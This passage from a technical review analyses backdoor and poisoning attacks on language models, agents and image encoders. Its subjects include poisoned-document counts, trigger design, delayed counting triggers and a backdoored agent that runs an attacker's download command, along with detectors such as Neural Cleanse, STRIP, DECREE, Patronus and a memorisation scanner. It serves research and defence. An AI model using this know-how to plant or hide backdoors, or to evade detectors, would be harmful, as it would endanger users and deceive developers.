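For judging exposure, it is safer to treat 250 poisoned documents as the number needed for one simple backdoor in a base model. The agent backdoor worked reliably only with hundreds of thousands of documents. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for website comments, an attacker would have to post more than 12 million comments to get 500,000 documents into a corpus, compared with about 6,300 comments for 250 documents. That rate was estimated from short comments, so longer documents might survive at a higher or lower rate.

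### What a test on frontier models would need

Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4B agent, because the success rate showed no sign of levelling off. But they tested only three sizes, all far smaller than those models, and the trend may not hold at larger sizes.

A convincing test would keep the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and its clean corpus grow together, and measure the finished agent after full post-training. The only runs that did this used low doses, and most scored zero. The test would also need a dose high enough to give a clear result in the smallest model, several random seeds at each model size, and a clean model for comparison.

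Estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs differ greatly depending on whether it requires a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the corpus. Olmo 3's larger model saw about 5.5 trillion tokens in pre-training. If an attack needs 0.1% of the corpus, it would take 5.5 billion poisoned tokens to attack this model. It would take only 100 million if the number needed is the same as in the 100-billion-token experiments.

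The training would also have to resemble current practice. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, while that Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170, and more clean text could weaken a backdoor. None of the experiments included a midtraining stage like Olmo 3's, and the attacker's command was always the same string. A backdoor that makes a coding agent write a different, subtle flaw into each program would be more worrying, and nobody knows whether pre-training poison can plant one that lasts.

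Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones remain when training ends. Few outside researchers can afford such a test. It would give direct evidence about the models people use, but it would mean deliberately adding a backdoor to a product.

### A trigger that never appears in the corpus

A developer who searches the training data for a suspected trigger can still miss a backdoor. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt when neither sequence was in the training data.

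Each training example pushes a model's weights in some direction. The researchers searched for other texts that push the weights in nearly the same direction as the secret would, and scattered those texts through the corpus. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The researchers tested models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the effect was strongest in the largest.

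The purpose was defensive: someone who publishes a dataset could add such texts and later use the secret prompt to check whether a company had trained a model on it. For the largest model, the probability of getting the observed result by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. But the test counts how often the secret tokens are among the model's 20 most likely predictions, so such a low probability doesn't mean the model would reliably produce the full response.

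As an attack, the method has serious weaknesses. The attacker needs the developer's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and enough computing power to train a similar model first. The poisoned texts are also jumbled strings of words, and when Bouaziz and colleagues ran an ordinary quality filter on them, it rated every one as low quality. They didn't test whether the secret survives post-training.

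## How trigger number, pattern, location and size affect success

A backdoor attack's success depends on the trigger as well as on the attacker's access and the amount of poison. Shen and colleagues varied the number, pattern, location and size of the trigger in attacks on MAE. They concluded that number and pattern matter a great deal in the pre-training phase and that location hardly matters. Their evidence on pattern is strong, but their tests of number and location are harder to interpret because several variables changed at once or the attack was too weak to reveal a difference.

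### Number

Nine triggers per picture turned a weak pre-training attack on MAE into a strong one, but three were almost as good.

| Triggers per poisoned picture | Share of the picture covered | ASR on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 53.04% |
| 3 | 15% | 95.97% |
| 9 | 45% | 98.89% |

The baseline was 50.21% with one trigger and 57.04% with nine. Shen and colleagues don't give a baseline for three triggers, but if it was between those two, the lift over baseline was between 39 and 46 points, about the same as the 41.85 points for nine.

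Adding triggers also covers more of the picture. Each trigger is 50 by 50 pixels and the picture is 224 by 224, so nine copies cover 22,500 of its 50,176 pixels. The nine copies are also spread across the whole picture. The test therefore can't separate the effects of the number of copies, the total area and the spread.

### What masking does to a trigger

Shen and colleagues blamed masking for the weakness of the single-trigger attack. MAE's patches are 16 pixels wide, so a 50-pixel trigger at a random position usually overlaps 16 of them, four in each direction. With 75% of patches hidden, the chance that the mask hides all 16 is about

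0.75^16 ≈ 1%

(The 7% figure for the release attack includes only the nine patches that the trigger filled completely.) On average, a quarter of the trigger remains visible.

Over 200 training passes, MAE received about 234,000 views of the roughly 1,170 airliner images stamped with the trigger, and the trigger was completely hidden in only about 2,000 of those views. The encoder therefore did receive the trigger, so the single-trigger attack must have failed for another reason.

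But masking does break the trigger into pieces. The chance that all 16 patches are visible is about one in four billion, so the encoder almost never receives a complete copy. Extra copies could help because a part that is hidden in one may be visible in another. The chance that a given part is visible in at least one copy is about 25% with one copy, 58% with three and 93% with nine. If this is why the attack improved, the number of copies matters.

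Area could also matter because triggers that cover more of the image make up more of what MAE has to reconstruct. One trigger accounts for only about 5% of the hidden pixels, so learning to reproduce it reduces the error very little. Nine triggers account for 45%, and a model that recognises the trigger from a few visible pieces can fill in much of the hidden area. Shen and colleagues tested neither explanation. The weak results for CAE, despite its lighter masking, also suggest that masking is only part of the explanation.

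### Separating number from area

A control experiment would vary the number of triggers and the area they cover independently:

| Stamp on each poisoned picture | Number of copies | Share of the picture covered |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger, 50 pixels wide | 1 | 5% |
| Nine triggers, about 17 pixels wide | 9 | 5% |
| One trigger, 150 pixels wide | 1 | 45% |
| Nine triggers, 50 pixels wide | 9 | 45% |

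If only area matters, the two stamps that cover 45% of the picture should work and the two small ones should fail. If only the number of copies matters, the two nine-copy stamps should work. If the nine-copy stamp that covers 45% is the only one that works, the attack needs both many copies and a large area.

The 150-pixel trigger also has a coarser pattern, because enlarging it makes each coloured cell three times as wide. A fifth stamp would avoid this by placing nine 50-pixel copies edge to edge in one block. It would have the same number of copies, total area and pattern as the nine scattered copies, so any difference in results would come from scattering them.

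The experimenter would also need to pre-train encoders with several random seeds and test them all on two versions of the same pictures, one with a single 50-pixel trigger and the other with the stamp used in training. The experimenter should test a clean encoder on both versions too, since the baseline changes with the stamp.

Shen and colleagues don't say how many triggers their test images carried. The clean model's baselines differ between the single-trigger and nine-trigger results, which suggests that the test images differed too. But the clean accuracies also differ slightly, so the clean models may not have been the same. An attacker could use a sticker if one trigger is enough to activate the finished backdoor, but if it takes nine, the attacker has to cover almost half of the picture, which is hard to do unnoticed and also hides much of the object.

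### Pattern

Success ranged from almost complete to none, depending on the pattern. The three coloured grids in this table are numbered as in the public set they came from. Baselines are in brackets.

| Pattern | STL10 | CIFAR10 | ImageNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 7.19% (13.36%) | 26.49% (34.75%) | 1.90% (6.30%) |
| Coloured, no. 10 | 97.74% (17.51%) | 98.89% (57.04%) | 61.00% (8.10%) |
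| Coloured, no. 12 | 98.05% (16.30%) | 61.96% (53.78%) | 70.80% (6.60%) |
| Coloured, no. 14 | 62.74% (19.10%) | 0.00% (57.61%) | 0.00% (8.00%) |

The white square scored below its baseline on all three tasks. Results also varied among the coloured triggers. Trigger 12 did slightly better than trigger 10 on STL10 and clearly better on ImageNet20, but it beat its baseline on CIFAR10 by only 8.18 points.

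The figures of 0.00% are the strangest. On CIFAR10, the clean model put more than half of the pictures with trigger 14 in the airplane class, and the poisoned model put none there. A model that had failed to learn the backdoor would have stayed near the baseline, so the poisoning had a large effect, apparently in the wrong direction. Pictures with the trigger may have ended up with very similar features that fell on the wrong side of the boundary around the airplane class. The STL10 classifier has a different boundary, which could explain why the same pattern worked there. A breakdown of the classes the model chose would test this idea, but the published results contain only the share in the target class, so they can't distinguish a trigger with no effect from one that reliably causes an error other than the intended one.

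Shen and colleagues leave the cause of these differences open. They suggest that without labels a model has trouble connecting a trigger to a class, but that applies equally to all four patterns. The white square more likely failed because plain white areas are common in photographs. The pre-training classes included envelopes, pillows and perfume bottles, so white may have been a poor clue that a picture showed an airliner. A coloured grid appears nowhere else in the data, and even a fragment of it is distinctive. This wouldn't explain why some coloured grids worked better than others.

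The four patterns may also not have been tested with the same number of triggers. The results for trigger 10 are those of the nine-trigger attack, so presumably all four patterns used nine copies. But the clean accuracies listed for the white square on STL10 and CIFAR10 match those of the single-trigger experiments. If the white square appeared only once per picture, part of its failure was due to the number of triggers, not the pattern. This doubt doesn't affect the differences between the coloured triggers.

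The effect of a trigger on contrastive models also varies widely with its pattern. Saha and colleagues stamped random pictures with triggers from the same public set. Trigger 10 reduced accuracy on triggered pictures from 46.46% with the clean encoder to 30.60%. Trigger 14 reduced it by about 4 points, and trigger 12 had no effect. There was no target class, so differences between classes can't explain the variation.

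Trigger 12 was one of the best against MAE, so a pattern's strength doesn't carry over from one pre-training method to another. The targeted attacks of Saha and colleagues show the same thing with the class and pattern held fixed:

| Target class and pattern | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat, no. 11 | 29.9% | 37.8% | 0.7% |
| Ambulance, no. 12 | 2.1% | 18.5% | 50.9% |

MSF was almost immune to the tabby cat trigger but by far the most vulnerable to the ambulance trigger. Each result comes from a single poisoned encoder, so some of the variation may be chance. Even so, one failed trigger is very weak evidence that a pre-training method is safe. An attacker who doesn't know the pre-training method can't be sure that a trigger tested on another model will work.

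### Location

Shen and colleagues tested location by putting one trigger on each poisoned picture, at a random position, in the centre or on the object itself, which they found with an object detector. Baselines are again in brackets.

| Placement | STL10 | CIFAR10 | ImageNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.88% (15.10%) | 53.04% (50.21%) | 21.40% (9.90%) |
| On the object | 26.88% (15.10%) | 53.85% (50.21%) | 20.40% (9.90%) |
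| Centre | 26.66% (17.51%) | 50.33% (57.04%) | 25.10% (8.10%) |

The differences between placements are small and look like noise, since each placement does best on one of the three tasks. But the attack barely worked with a single trigger in any location, so this test was unlikely to show an effect of location. A fairer test would use three triggers, which worked well on CIFAR10, and compare scattering them with grouping them in the centre or in a corner.

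Central placement has the same baselines as the nine-trigger attack on all three tasks. A baseline comes from a clean model, so it should depend only on the test pictures. Either the test pictures for this row carried nine triggers, or someone copied the baselines from the wrong experiment. Using the baseline from the other two rows would change the lift for central placement on CIFAR10 from −6.71 points to +0.12.

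Masking gives no reason to expect a location effect, since every patch has the same 25% chance of being visible. Contrastive learning is different because it crops each picture. Suppose a square trigger of width e is in the centre of a picture of width r, and the crop has width s. The chance that the crop contains the whole trigger is

((s − e) / (r − s))²

for crops up to (r + e)/2 wide, and larger crops always contain it. A crop half as wide as a 224-pixel picture contains a central 50-pixel trigger about 31% of the time. If the trigger is in a corner, the chance is below one in 10,000.

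Chen and colleagues prove that the centre of the image is the best place for the trigger in their Noisy Alignment attack, whatever the crop size. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) contains a similar proof for images that combine a trigger with an object from the target class, where the best place is the centre of the area beside the object. Both proofs concern how often a crop contains the trigger. They don't establish how much the trigger's location changes the attack success rate, and the encoder may still learn something from a crop that contains only part of the trigger.

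Shen and colleagues say the weak effect of location differs from the findings of Saha and colleagues. However, the version of the Saha study that covers MAE places every trigger at random and doesn't compare locations. Its closest evidence is that the attack nearly failed when only one of the two altered copies had the trigger. This indirectly supports the idea that location matters in contrastive learning, because a trigger near the edge will often be missing from one of the two crops.

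### Size

Larger triggers worked better in every phase, but the size needed was very different.

| Phase and task | Trigger | ASR with a smaller trigger | ASR at 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream, STL10 | One white square | 96.58% at 10 pixels | 97.40% |
| Release, CIFAR10 | One white square | 36.71% at 10 pixels | 96.48% |
| Pre-training, STL10 | Nine coloured squares | 25.63% at 30 pixels | 97.74% |

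In the downstream phase, a 10-pixel square trigger covering 0.2% of the picture was enough for the backdoor to work, because training on false labels makes the classifier give heavy weight to even a slight change in the features.

In the release attack, the encoder itself has to respond to the square. A 10-pixel square in the corner of the picture fits inside one of the 196 patches, so that patch has to outweigh all the others. A 50-pixel square touches 16 patches. This probably explains much of the difference, although longer training might make a small trigger work.

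Shen and colleagues take the trigger sizes as further evidence that pre-training is the hardest phase to attack. That conclusion is probably right, but the sizes are a poor measure of how much harder it is, because the tasks, patterns, number of copies and poisoning rates all differ between the rows. With a white square, the pre-training attack didn't work even at 50 pixels.

As the trigger grew, accuracy on clean images fell in the downstream attack but hardly changed in the other two phases. After the pre-training attack, for example, clean accuracy on STL10 was 62.70% with 10-pixel triggers and 62.39% with 50-pixel ones. A user who measured only clean accuracy would therefore have learned nothing about the trigger.

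The size test also suggests that neither a high number of copies nor a large total area is enough if each copy is small. Nine 30-pixel triggers cover 16% of a picture, slightly more than the 15% covered by three 50-pixel triggers. They also leave slightly more trigger visible on average after masking (2,025 pixels compared with 1,875). Yet the nine small triggers reached only 25.63% on STL10, while the three large ones reached 95.97% on CIFAR10. The tasks differ, but both were about equally vulnerable to nine large triggers once the baselines are taken into account.

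This evidence is only suggestive. A 30-pixel trigger has coloured cells about 7 pixels wide, which may make its pattern harder to learn. The triggers on the test pictures presumably shrank as well, so the encoder may have learned the backdoor but failed to respond to such small triggers. Testing the same encoder with both trigger sizes would show whether it had learned the backdoor.

Some researchers test two properties together. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on image captioning that used six trigger placements with each of four sizes, from 15 to 30 pixels, and reports that it was robust in all 24 combinations. With a 20-pixel trigger at a random position, the success rate was 98.6%. Testing combinations can reveal effects that separate tests would miss, such as a small trigger failing only in a corner. But differences are hard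 to detect when an attack succeeds close to 100% of the time in every combination, just as they are when it barely works.

### Repetition in text

An attacker can also repeat a text trigger. Shen, Ji and colleagues, who tied triggers in BERT to fixed output vectors, argued that this makes the usual attack success rate misleading, because one trigger word may have no effect in a long email while ten may dominate a short review. They measured the smallest number of insertions at random positions that changes the classifier's answer. The table gives the averages for five triggers, each planted in a separate model.

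| Task | Text length relative to short film reviews | Insertions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 4 | 1.30 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 13 | 1.53 |
| Spam (Enron) | 14 | 5.02 |
| Spam (Ling-Spam) | 38 | 6.17 |

Longer texts generally needed more trigger insertions, but the Enron emails needed more than three times as many as the long film reviews, which are about the same length. The number needed also depends on the task the user trains the model to do.

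Putting more copies of the trigger in each poisoned text generally made the finished backdoor harder to activate. Shen, Ji and colleagues trained five models, using one, three, five, seven and nine copies per poisoned text. After fine-tuning, changing the answer took an average of 1.23, 1.16, 1.77, 4.98 and 10.09 trigger insertions, respectively, probably because the models had learned the repetition as part of the trigger.

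If something similar happens in MAE, an encoder poisoned with nine triggers per image might respond poorly to a single trigger, so the number of triggers on the test images would matter a lot. But the two attacks are quite different, because the BERT attacker sets the features of triggered text directly, while the MAE attacker has to rely on the developer's training.

Size also affects text triggers differently from image triggers. Shen, Ji and colleagues compared nine trigger words, one for each length from one to nine BERT tokens. On product reviews, the one-token word needed 1.29 insertions, the four-token word 1.00, the five-token word 2.25 and the eight-token word 1.06. The number of insertions showed no trend with length, but with only one word per length, the test can't separate the effect of length from that of the word itself.

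Part of a trigger may not work on its own, even if the whole trigger is only two letters long. BERT splits one tested trigger, "uw", into two tokens. Inserting only the first token never activated the backdoor, however often it was repeated. When both were present, BERT's early layers added information from the second token to the first, and its later layers relied heavily on the first to summarize the text.

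### Triggers that accumulate

A backdoor can also count triggers across separate inputs. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a BERT backdoor that stays inactive until the model has received about 500 inputs with the trigger. An input counts if it contains exactly two of four chosen tokens. After that, the model gives the attacker's answer to inputs with the trigger.

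In tests on four text-classification datasets, the attack almost never succeeded before the trigger count reached the threshold, apart from a few successes at counts between 400 and 500. Above the threshold, the success rate was between 98.7% and 100%. The count covers everything the model processes, so the triggers could come from many users over several months.

The researchers added a small program to BERT that keeps the total and then pushes the output towards the target class, so BERT itself doesn't learn to count. The attack therefore requires someone to alter the model's structure, for instance when packaging it for release, because poisoned data alone wouldn't be enough. The researchers acknowledge that a careful manual inspection could find the added program. The count also returns to zero when someone reloads the model, unless the attacker arranges for it to be saved.

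Such a counter makes the chance of activation vary, but ordinary testing assumes it is constant, as did the calculation for 1,000 prompts without an activation. A tester who knew the exact trigger and tried it 300 times would probably see no activation, and 300 more tries after a restart would give the same result.

Ding and colleagues argue that the delay makes everyday words usable as triggers. Without it, the backdoor would activate every time a common word appeared, and the model's accuracy would collapse, which the user would notice. Their experiments did not test this argument because they used only rare tokens as triggers. They chose rare tokens because the attack success rate has no clear meaning when ordinary test texts also contain the trigger.

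Shen, Ji and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by the word "the", which appeared about 40,000 times in the 8,000 reviews used for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still had a clean accuracy of 94.20%, and adding "the" an average of 1.72 times changed its answer. They found that a few ordinary uses of the word had no effect and that the backdoor activated only above a certain count. A model can therefore learn a threshold for the number of triggers in a single text without an added counter.

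In that experiment, a trigger word's frequency had no clear effect on how many insertions it needed. "Useful", which appeared 128 times, needed 3.46 insertions, and "that", which appeared about 8,000 times, needed 4.29. Words that matter to the user's task needed far more insertions, 8.40 for "great" and 14.8 for "bad".

### Rare and ordinary strings

Trigger choice appears to matter far more in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment, where the backdoor came from pre-training text. The table gives Pass@32 after all post-training, averaged over three seeds, with the range in brackets.

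| Model | Rare string in a block of context | Rare string at a random position | Ordinary string in a file path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 1.3% (0.0–2.2%) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) |
| 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 4.8% (0.2–7.4%) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) |
| 4B | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 12.5% (1.9–22.4%) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) |

In the two larger models, even the worst seed with the ordinary string was more successful than the best seed with the rare one, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is wider on individual answers. In the 4B agent, the ordinary string produced the attacker's command in 50.9% of answers and the rare string in 1.8%.

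However, the two triggers came with different requests. The rare string appeared alongside simple shell tasks, such as finding files or checking logs. Hu and colleagues removed any of these tasks that might prompt a download by itself, including requests to install or set up software. The ordinary string appeared in requests that do call for a download, such as preparing a group of servers with a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script is a natural answer to such a request, so the backdoor only has to supply the attacker's address, whereas it has to replace the whole answer to a request to list recently changed files.

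The difference between 10.5% and 92.7% therefore combines the effects of the string and the request. To separate them, a researcher could put the rare string in the setup requests and the company's file path in the simple shell tasks. A researcher could also keep the setup requests and change the company name in the path. The published tests without a trigger used other shell tasks, so they don't show how much of the ordinary-string result depends on that name. The clean models scored zero, which shows that the poison was necessary.

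The high figure reflects both the string and the request, but this matters less when judging the danger of the attack, because an attacker would choose a trigger that occurs in requests where the malicious command fits. The figure is a fair measure of that combination. It does not show that ordinary strings are generally nine times as effective as rare ones, and the ordinary string had no advantage in the runs with few poisoned documents.

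Triggers also vary in how closely an input must match them. The agent responded to the company's name even in unfamiliar file paths, but the Llama models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests mostly ignored phrases that only resembled their trigger. The training data probably explains the difference, since the agent's poisoned data contained many different paths, while the Llama models' poisoned data repeated one fixed phrase.

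### Position in text

Hu and colleagues tested position more cleanly than trigger type. They kept the 1,000 shell tasks and the rare string the same and changed only how the string appeared. In one version, it was part of a short block of context after the task, such as a chat message or a log extract. In the other, it stood alone between two words of the task. The 4B agent averaged 10.5% and 12.5%, a very small gap compared with the differences between seeds, and neither version scored consistently higher on the smaller models.

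The attack was weak in both versions, which again makes a small effect hard to detect. Both versions also put the string in the user's message, so the experiment doesn't cover an attacker who hides a trigger on a web page for the agent to retrieve during a task.

Position can have a very large effect in other text backdoors. Shen, Ji and colleagues examined a published BERT model with NeuBA backdoors. One of its triggers, a mathematical symbol, had an attack success rate of 98.7% with a single copy at the beginning of the text. At random positions, it took an average of 4.38 copies of the same symbol to change the answer. Their own triggers, which they had planted at random positions, took 2.12 copies on average and depended less on being at the beginning. A model may learn a trigger's usual position along with the trigger, so a test that tries a suspicious word in only one place can miss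 a backdoor that works almost every time in another.

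## Which checks suit which phase

A user who doesn't know the trigger can still look for traces that a backdoor leaves. Shen and colleagues tested three existing detectors on their image attacks. Neural Cleanse inspects a finished model, STRIP inspects the inputs that reach it, and spectral signatures inspects training data. Someone who downloads an encoder has the model and will see the inputs, but rarely has the pre-training data, which usually only the developer can check.

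### How the three detectors work

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier choose that class almost every time. In a clean classifier, the changes needed for the different classes are of broadly similar size. In a backdoored one, the target class should need a much smaller change, because the trigger is a shortcut to it. The detector then measures how unusual the smallest change is:

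anomaly index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of the sizes from their median. If the median is 100 pixels and the deviation is 10, a class that needs only 20 pixels has an index of 5.4. The detector reports a backdoor when the index is above 2, which in this example means a change smaller than about 70 pixels.

STRIP checks each picture sent to a deployed classifier by blending it with several others and classifying the blends. If a picture of a dog is blended in turn with a ship, a frog and a truck, the answers normally vary. If the dog picture carries a trigger, the classifier may choose the target class every time. STRIP measures the variety of the answers as entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when every answer is the same, and STRIP rejects pictures whose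 entropy is unusually low.

Spectral signatures works on a dataset before or after training. It needs a model to turn each picture into features f(x), and it finds v, the direction in which those features vary most. Each picture gets an outlier score:

score = ((f(x) − average features) · v)²

Poisoned pictures share a trigger, which tends to shift their features in the same direction. If this shift accounts for much of the variation in the data, v points along it and the poisoned pictures get high scores. The defender then removes the highest-scoring pictures.

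### Results by phase

| Phase | Task | Neural Cleanse index | Triggered pictures STRIP missed | Ordinary pictures STRIP rejected | Spectral signatures: score for poisoned and clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream | CIFAR10 | 2.27 | 0.75% | 2.25% | 7.83 and 5.67 at 50% poison; 5.55 and 7.82 at 1% |
| Downstream | STL10 | 2.15 | 7.50% | 2.19% | 10.87 and 7.79 at 50% poison; 3.49 and 6.71 at 1% |
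| Release | CIFAR10 | 0.82 | 99.50% | 3.00% | Not applicable |
| Release | STL10 | 1.48 | 99.38% | 0.94% | Not applicable |
| Pre-training (nine triggers) | CIFAR10 | 1.57 | 11.00% | 4.25% | 7.51 and 4.31 at 4.5% poison, on ImageNet20 |
| Pre-training (nine triggers) | STL10 | 1.97 | 94.06% | 1.56% | Same pre-training data as for CIFAR10 |

Neural Cleanse flagged only the downstream attack, for which it also identified the correct target class. STRIP also did well against the downstream attack but failed almost completely against altered weights. Against poisoned pre-training data, STRIP caught most triggered images on CIFAR10 but very few on STL10, so a firm couldn't rely on it to detect this kind of poisoning.

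The spectral signatures detector scored poisoned pictures higher than clean ones in the pre-training data, and also in the downstream data when half the pictures had a white square added as the trigger. At a downstream poisoning rate of 1%, which a real attacker would be more likely to use, the clean pictures scored higher, so the defender would mostly have removed good data. The attack still succeeded on 94.67% of triggered CIFAR10 pictures at that rate.

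The way the outlier score is calculated explains the failure. If a share ε of the pictures is shifted by a distance D, the variance in that direction grows by ε(1 − ε)D². This is 0.25D² when half the dataset is poisoned and about 0.01D² when 1% is. At the lower rate, ordinary differences between pictures can easily produce more variance than the poison does, and v then points along one of those differences. The pre-training result might not hold at lower rates either. Shen and colleagues ran the detector at a poisoning rate of 4.5%, but the attack also worked at 1.5%.

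The scores compare poisoned pictures with clean ones using knowledge of which were which. A defender would have to choose a cut-off without that knowledge, so the scores aren't detection rates. The paper is also inconsistent about which data the detector inspected. In the appendix, it inspected the pre-training data for the downstream attack and the downstream data for the pre-training attack, but the results list the opposite. The results are presumably right, since the datasets named in the appendix would have contained no poison.

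### Why altered weights escaped

Two of the three methods missed the release attack, and the third, spectral signatures, had no poisoned data to inspect. The abstract's statement that none of the three can detect the attack is less precise.

Shen and colleagues don't explain why Neural Cleanse missed the altered encoder, but their tests of trigger size suggest a possible reason. The release attack needed a much larger white square than the downstream attack, so the smallest change that forces the target class may stand out less from the changes needed for other classes. This evidence is indirect because the researchers planted a separate backdoor for each trigger size.

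The paper suggests that the attack evades STRIP by making a triggered picture resemble the reference picture so closely that the detector treats it as clean. An ordinary photograph of a truck passes STRIP because blending it with a ship or a dog changes the model's answer. A dog with the trigger could pass for the same reason if blending fades the white square enough to weaken its effect. The classes the model chose for the blends would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the entropies.

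### One detector of each kind

These results are weak evidence about model, input and data checks in general. They cover only one method of each kind, and the STL10 indices are so close to the threshold that they hardly separate the phases. An index of 2.15 counted as a detection and 1.97 as a miss. Shen and colleagues give no indices for clean classifiers, so Neural Cleanse's false-alarm rate in this setting is unknown.

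Neural Cleanse caught the tampering in another release-phase experiment, but only when the task included the attacker's target class. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) altered one contrastive encoder so that it represented triggered pictures like a house number "one", then ran Neural Cleanse on three classifiers built on it. The index was 2.18 for house numbers, 1.23 for STL10 and 1.49 for road signs. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, both tasks included the target class, trucks, but Neural Cleanse still missed the attack. Each study altered only one encoder, so it isn't clear whether the model, the trigger or chance made the difference.

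Detectors also transfer poorly between kinds of model. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US programme on backdoor detection, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that techniques designed for image models often failed on language models and needed substantial work to adapt. Statistical analysis of weights was fast and worked best on small models when known clean examples were available for comparison. Searching for the trigger took more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

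### Scanning an encoder directly

Neural Cleanse needs a classifier with a list of classes, which someone who has just downloaded an encoder doesn't have. In 2023 Feng and colleagues published DECREE, which inspects the encoder itself. The release attack gives every triggered picture nearly the same features as the reference picture, so the triggered pictures' features are also similar to one another. DECREE relies on this similarity.

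The effect is large. In one altered encoder, the average cosine similarity between random pictures rose from 0.24 to 0.99 when they carried the trigger. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE searches for the smallest patch that produces this collapse:

minimise the size of the patch, subject to an average similarity above 0.99 between patched pictures

Feng and colleagues' scanner reports a backdoor if the patch it finds is smaller than 10% of the largest possible size. The search doesn't use labels or a target class, but it needs some ordinary pictures. These normally came from a small sample of the encoder's pre-training data, though pictures from another dataset also worked when that data wasn't available. In a speed test, the search took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder, while training a classifier for the older scanners took more than an hour.

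DECREE caught 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. All three misses were attacks that used captions as the target. A caption can be phrased in many ways, which probably spreads out the features of the triggered pictures. But the test favoured the detector because Feng and colleagues included only strong backdoors, with a success rate of at least 99% for attacks that used a picture as the target. They also found that DECREE may miss stealthier attacks and triggers spread over the whole picture. TransTroj's trigger is a faint pattern that covers the whole picture.

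The detector's developers also tested it against an attack designed to evade its search. The altered encoder passed, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. That weakens the attack considerably, though the backdoor is still dangerous.

All the encoders in the main test were trained with contrastive learning, so the figures may not apply to MAE or CAE. DECREE may still catch backdoors added to MAE by altering its weights, because that attack used the same objective and its white square covered 5% of the picture, half of DECREE's limit. Nine-trigger poisoning might be harder to catch because its triggers cover 45% of the picture, and DECREE would pass the encoder unless a much smaller patch also worked.

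### Searching for trigger words

Patronus, which Zhao and colleagues published in December 2025, applies a similar idea to language models such as BERT. It was built for attacks that tie each trigger to a fixed output. In a backdoored BERT, texts with the same trigger had an average similarity of 0.99 to one another and 0.08 to clean texts. In a clean BERT, texts with the trigger words still had a similarity of 0.97 to clean texts.

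Patronus can't adjust words gradually, as an image scanner can adjust pixels, so it uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement word would improve the search, swaps in the best candidates and repeats. Because attackers often plant several triggers, it searches for several at once and favours words whose effects differ. A candidate counts as a trigger if texts containing it have a similarity below 0.4 to clean texts and above 0.9 to one another.

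The scanner recognised 435 of 436 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 15 clean ones. Its most thorough search recovered at least 98.85% of single-token triggers, but between 77.01% and 86.32% of those that were longer words. Only 52.53% of the words the scanner flagged in backdoored models were planted triggers. Zhao and colleagues think planting several triggers together gives other words a similar effect. A firm that blocked every flagged word would therefore reject some harmless messages.

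The flagged words can also help repair the model. Zhao and colleagues added them to labelled training texts, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model on these texts. This reduced the attack success rate of Shen, Ji and colleagues' backdoor on short film reviews from 100% to 7.67%, about the same as the 8.02% for a clean model. Accuracy on ordinary reviews didn't change. Pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem unimportant, left a success rate of 47.97%.

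Patronus has had little testing outside this setting. The attacks tested came from two closely related families. The experiment with a generative model used GPT-Neo, which has only 1.3 billion parameters, for classification, so it provides very little evidence of how Patronus would perform on a modern assistant.

### Reconstructing triggers from memorised data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft released in February for models that generate text. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise training examples. The backdoored models in their experiments reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones, often with the trigger included. The scanner works in four steps:

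1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing words, to get a variety of outputs.
2. It looks for strings that recur in those outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and scores its effect on the model.
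4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of an active backdoor:

score = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × similarity to the normal answer)

The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate string. In backdoored models it tends to be low for the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The entropy term measures how varied the next words could be, and it falls when the backdoor forces a particular answer. The similarity term is low when the normal answer becomes unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

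The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that write insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. For the 15 clean models in the Patronus test, the limit is 18%. Even a 1% rate would mean tens of thousands of false alarms on a hub with millions of models.

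A partial trigger is often enough for detection. In the smallest model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove this advantage.

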